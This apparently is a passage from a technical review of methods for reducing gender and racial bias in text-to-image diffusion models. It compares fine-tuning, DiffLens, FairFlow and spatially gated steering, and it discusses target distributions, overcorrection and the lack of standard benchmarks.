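Fine-tuning and DiffLens both turn a gender split of roughly 90/10 into one of about 53/47. Fine-tuning does much better on race, and DiffLens on age. The age comparison may be unfair, because fine-tuning left age almost unchanged, which suggests the released model had not been trained on it.

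DiffLens has the better FID, but Shi and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model's pictures as high quality. On gender, those pictures also stayed slightly closer to the originals (a CLIP similarity of 0.88, against 0.85 for DiffLens). The comparison covers only four occupations, which is too few to establish which approach works better in general. DiffLens also has a separate edit for each attribute, whereas one fine-tuned model produced all the fine-tuning results.

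### Tracing stereotypes to layers

Shi and colleagues tested DiffLens only on the U-Net's bottleneck and left diffusion transformers for future work. *FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first looks for the layers where a diffusion transformer determines the gender or race of the person in the image.

The researchers generate two pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differ only in gender, such as "a male doctor" and "a female doctor". They repeat the first run but, during the first 30% of denoising, replace one layer's image output with the output from the second run. If the new picture looks much more like the second one, that layer carries information about gender. In FLUX.1-dev, the effect peaked at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54. In Stable Diffusion 3, it was strongest at layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22.

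For each of these layers, FairFlow learns a vector that makes the internal features of one prompt resemble those of the other. At run time, it adds the vectors during the same early steps and rescales the features to their original length. FairFlow is a feature-level method because its training objective covers how to change a person's apparent group, not how often to change it. The operator sets the proportions by choosing how often to apply each vector.

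How closely the pictures follow those proportions depends on how reliably the vectors work. Suppose an operator wants an even split and applies the female vector to half the pictures and the male vector to the other half. If the male vector always produces a man but the female one produces a woman only 80% of the time and a man otherwise, 60% of the pictures will show men.

Chen and colleagues tested FairFlow on 100 occupations, with a fairness score that runs from 0 when all pictures show one group to 1 when every group appears equally often:

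| Model | Gender | Race | Gender and race |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, unedited | 0.084 | 0.164 | 0.135 |
| FLUX.1-dev, FairFlow | 0.600 | 0.489 | 0.556 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, unedited | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, FairFlow | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |

For gender, a score of 0.084 corresponds to a 96/4 split and 0.600 to a 70/30 split. The remaining imbalance may be smaller than 70/30, because the study used only six pictures per occupation. If the score is an average over occupations, a model that chose the gender in each picture by a fair coin toss would score only about 0.69.

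Image quality fell slightly in most settings, for example from 0.735 to 0.725 for gender on FLUX.1-dev. The largest drop was from 0.749 to 0.670, when FairFlow changed gender and race together on Stable Diffusion 3. The edit added 0.06 seconds per image. BiasNeuron, which fine-tunes selected neurons, reached a gender score of only 0.276 on FLUX.1-dev and 0.128 on Stable Diffusion 3. Those scores are for one training method, and distribution matching was not tested.

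The choice of layers matters less than the paper suggests. With random layers in Stable Diffusion 3, the gender score still rose from 0.113 to 0.430, about two thirds of the full improvement. The result for race was similar (0.506 with random layers, 0.656 with the chosen ones). Training the vectors mattered more, since vectors computed by subtraction alone gave a gender score of only 0.090.

The layer analysis also suggests why removing bias from the text embedding may not be enough. In Stable Diffusion 3, the internal representation of a neutral prompt soon moved towards that of the stereotyped prompt. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the joint processing of text and image, which lets the image being generated influence the text representation. FairFlow changes only the image side, but it also moved the text representation away from the stereotype.

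Newer generators are not necessarily fairer to people. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) found that general-purpose models became less biased between 2022 and 2024, while models tuned for an artistic style were more biased. But the prompts asked for everyday objects and the measures counted things such as unrequested objects, so the finding does not show that newer models are fairer to people. FLUX.1-dev, one of the more recent open models, produced the 96/4 gender split.

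### Several people in one picture

A generator's pictures can also be balanced overall without any of them showing a mixed group. For example, half of its pictures of "a group of nurses" might show only women and the other half only men. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, found that applying one correction to the whole scene can make the people in a picture more alike than they would be without it.

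Their method finds each person's outline in the network's attention maps partway through generation. It then assigns each person a gender and race at random and computes a separate velocity vᵢ for that assignment. The combined velocity is

v + λ Σ (vᵢ − v) × Mᵢ

where Mᵢ is 1 inside person i's outline and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets the strength. Each person therefore needs an extra run of the network at every step where the method is active.

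Assigning people separately produced mixed groups on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, with image quality close to the original. As Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön point out, this method makes groups more varied almost by definition, so the more informative result is that the overall balance stayed competitive with other methods. The fine-tuning loss of Shen and colleagues uses only the largest face in a picture, so it does not directly train the model to vary the others.

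### Who chooses the proportions?

Someone has to choose the target distribution for any method that aims for one. Smith and colleagues describe two common targets: equal shares for all groups, and real-world statistics, such as the share of women in an occupation according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. In one study they cite, only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce figures.

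The two targets can conflict. If 90% of a country's nurses are women, an even split misrepresents the profession, but a 90/10 split repeats the pattern that debiasing was meant to weaken. Workforce statistics also differ between countries, and a generator may have no information about where its user lives. Smith and colleagues found that researchers mostly don't defend their choice of target. They also warn that a generator can reach a 50/50 split and still serve one group worse, for instance by drawing it less accurately.

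Some prompts imply a person's gender and race without stating them. For example, a portrait of a US president from the 1800s should show a white man. In February 2024, Google paused the generation of images of people in its Gemini assistant after a backlash over historically inaccurate pictures. The episode is a standard example of overcorrection, in which a system adds variety that contradicts the context. A debiasing method therefore also needs a way to decide which prompts it should apply to. Neutral occupation prompts, the main test for both DiffLens and FairFlow, can't show whether a system makes that decision well.

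Feature edits make the target easier to change. An operator can choose new proportions for FairFlow without retraining, or switch it off for a historical prompt. *Debias Anything* (2026) steers a whole batch of images towards chosen proportions, using pairs of prompts to define the attribute. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) adjusts the text embedding as the model generates the image, also without retraining. Fine-tuning builds the target into the weights, so a new target usually requires another training run.

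Few studies specify how close to the target a generator must come. Smith and colleagues call for anyone who claims that a generator is fair to state a tolerance and allow for sampling error. Suppose women must appear in 45% to 55% of pictures. A generator seems to pass if 52 pictures in a sample of 100 show women, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 62%, so the test can't confirm that it does.

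The survey also found no standard benchmark for debiasing generators. A 70/30 gender split would score 70 on Wu and colleagues' measure, 0.28 on Shi and colleagues' measure, and 0.60 on Chen and colleagues' measure, where higher is better. The studies also use different gender classifiers, prompts and measures of image quality.

Smith and colleagues propose that a common benchmark should measure five things together: bias measured against a stated target, image quality, how well images match the prompt, performance on new concepts, and side effects. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* found that reducing one bias in a generator can worsen another, which is why side effects should be included. The benchmark would also need to cover closed commercial generators, since the results above come almost entirely from open models.
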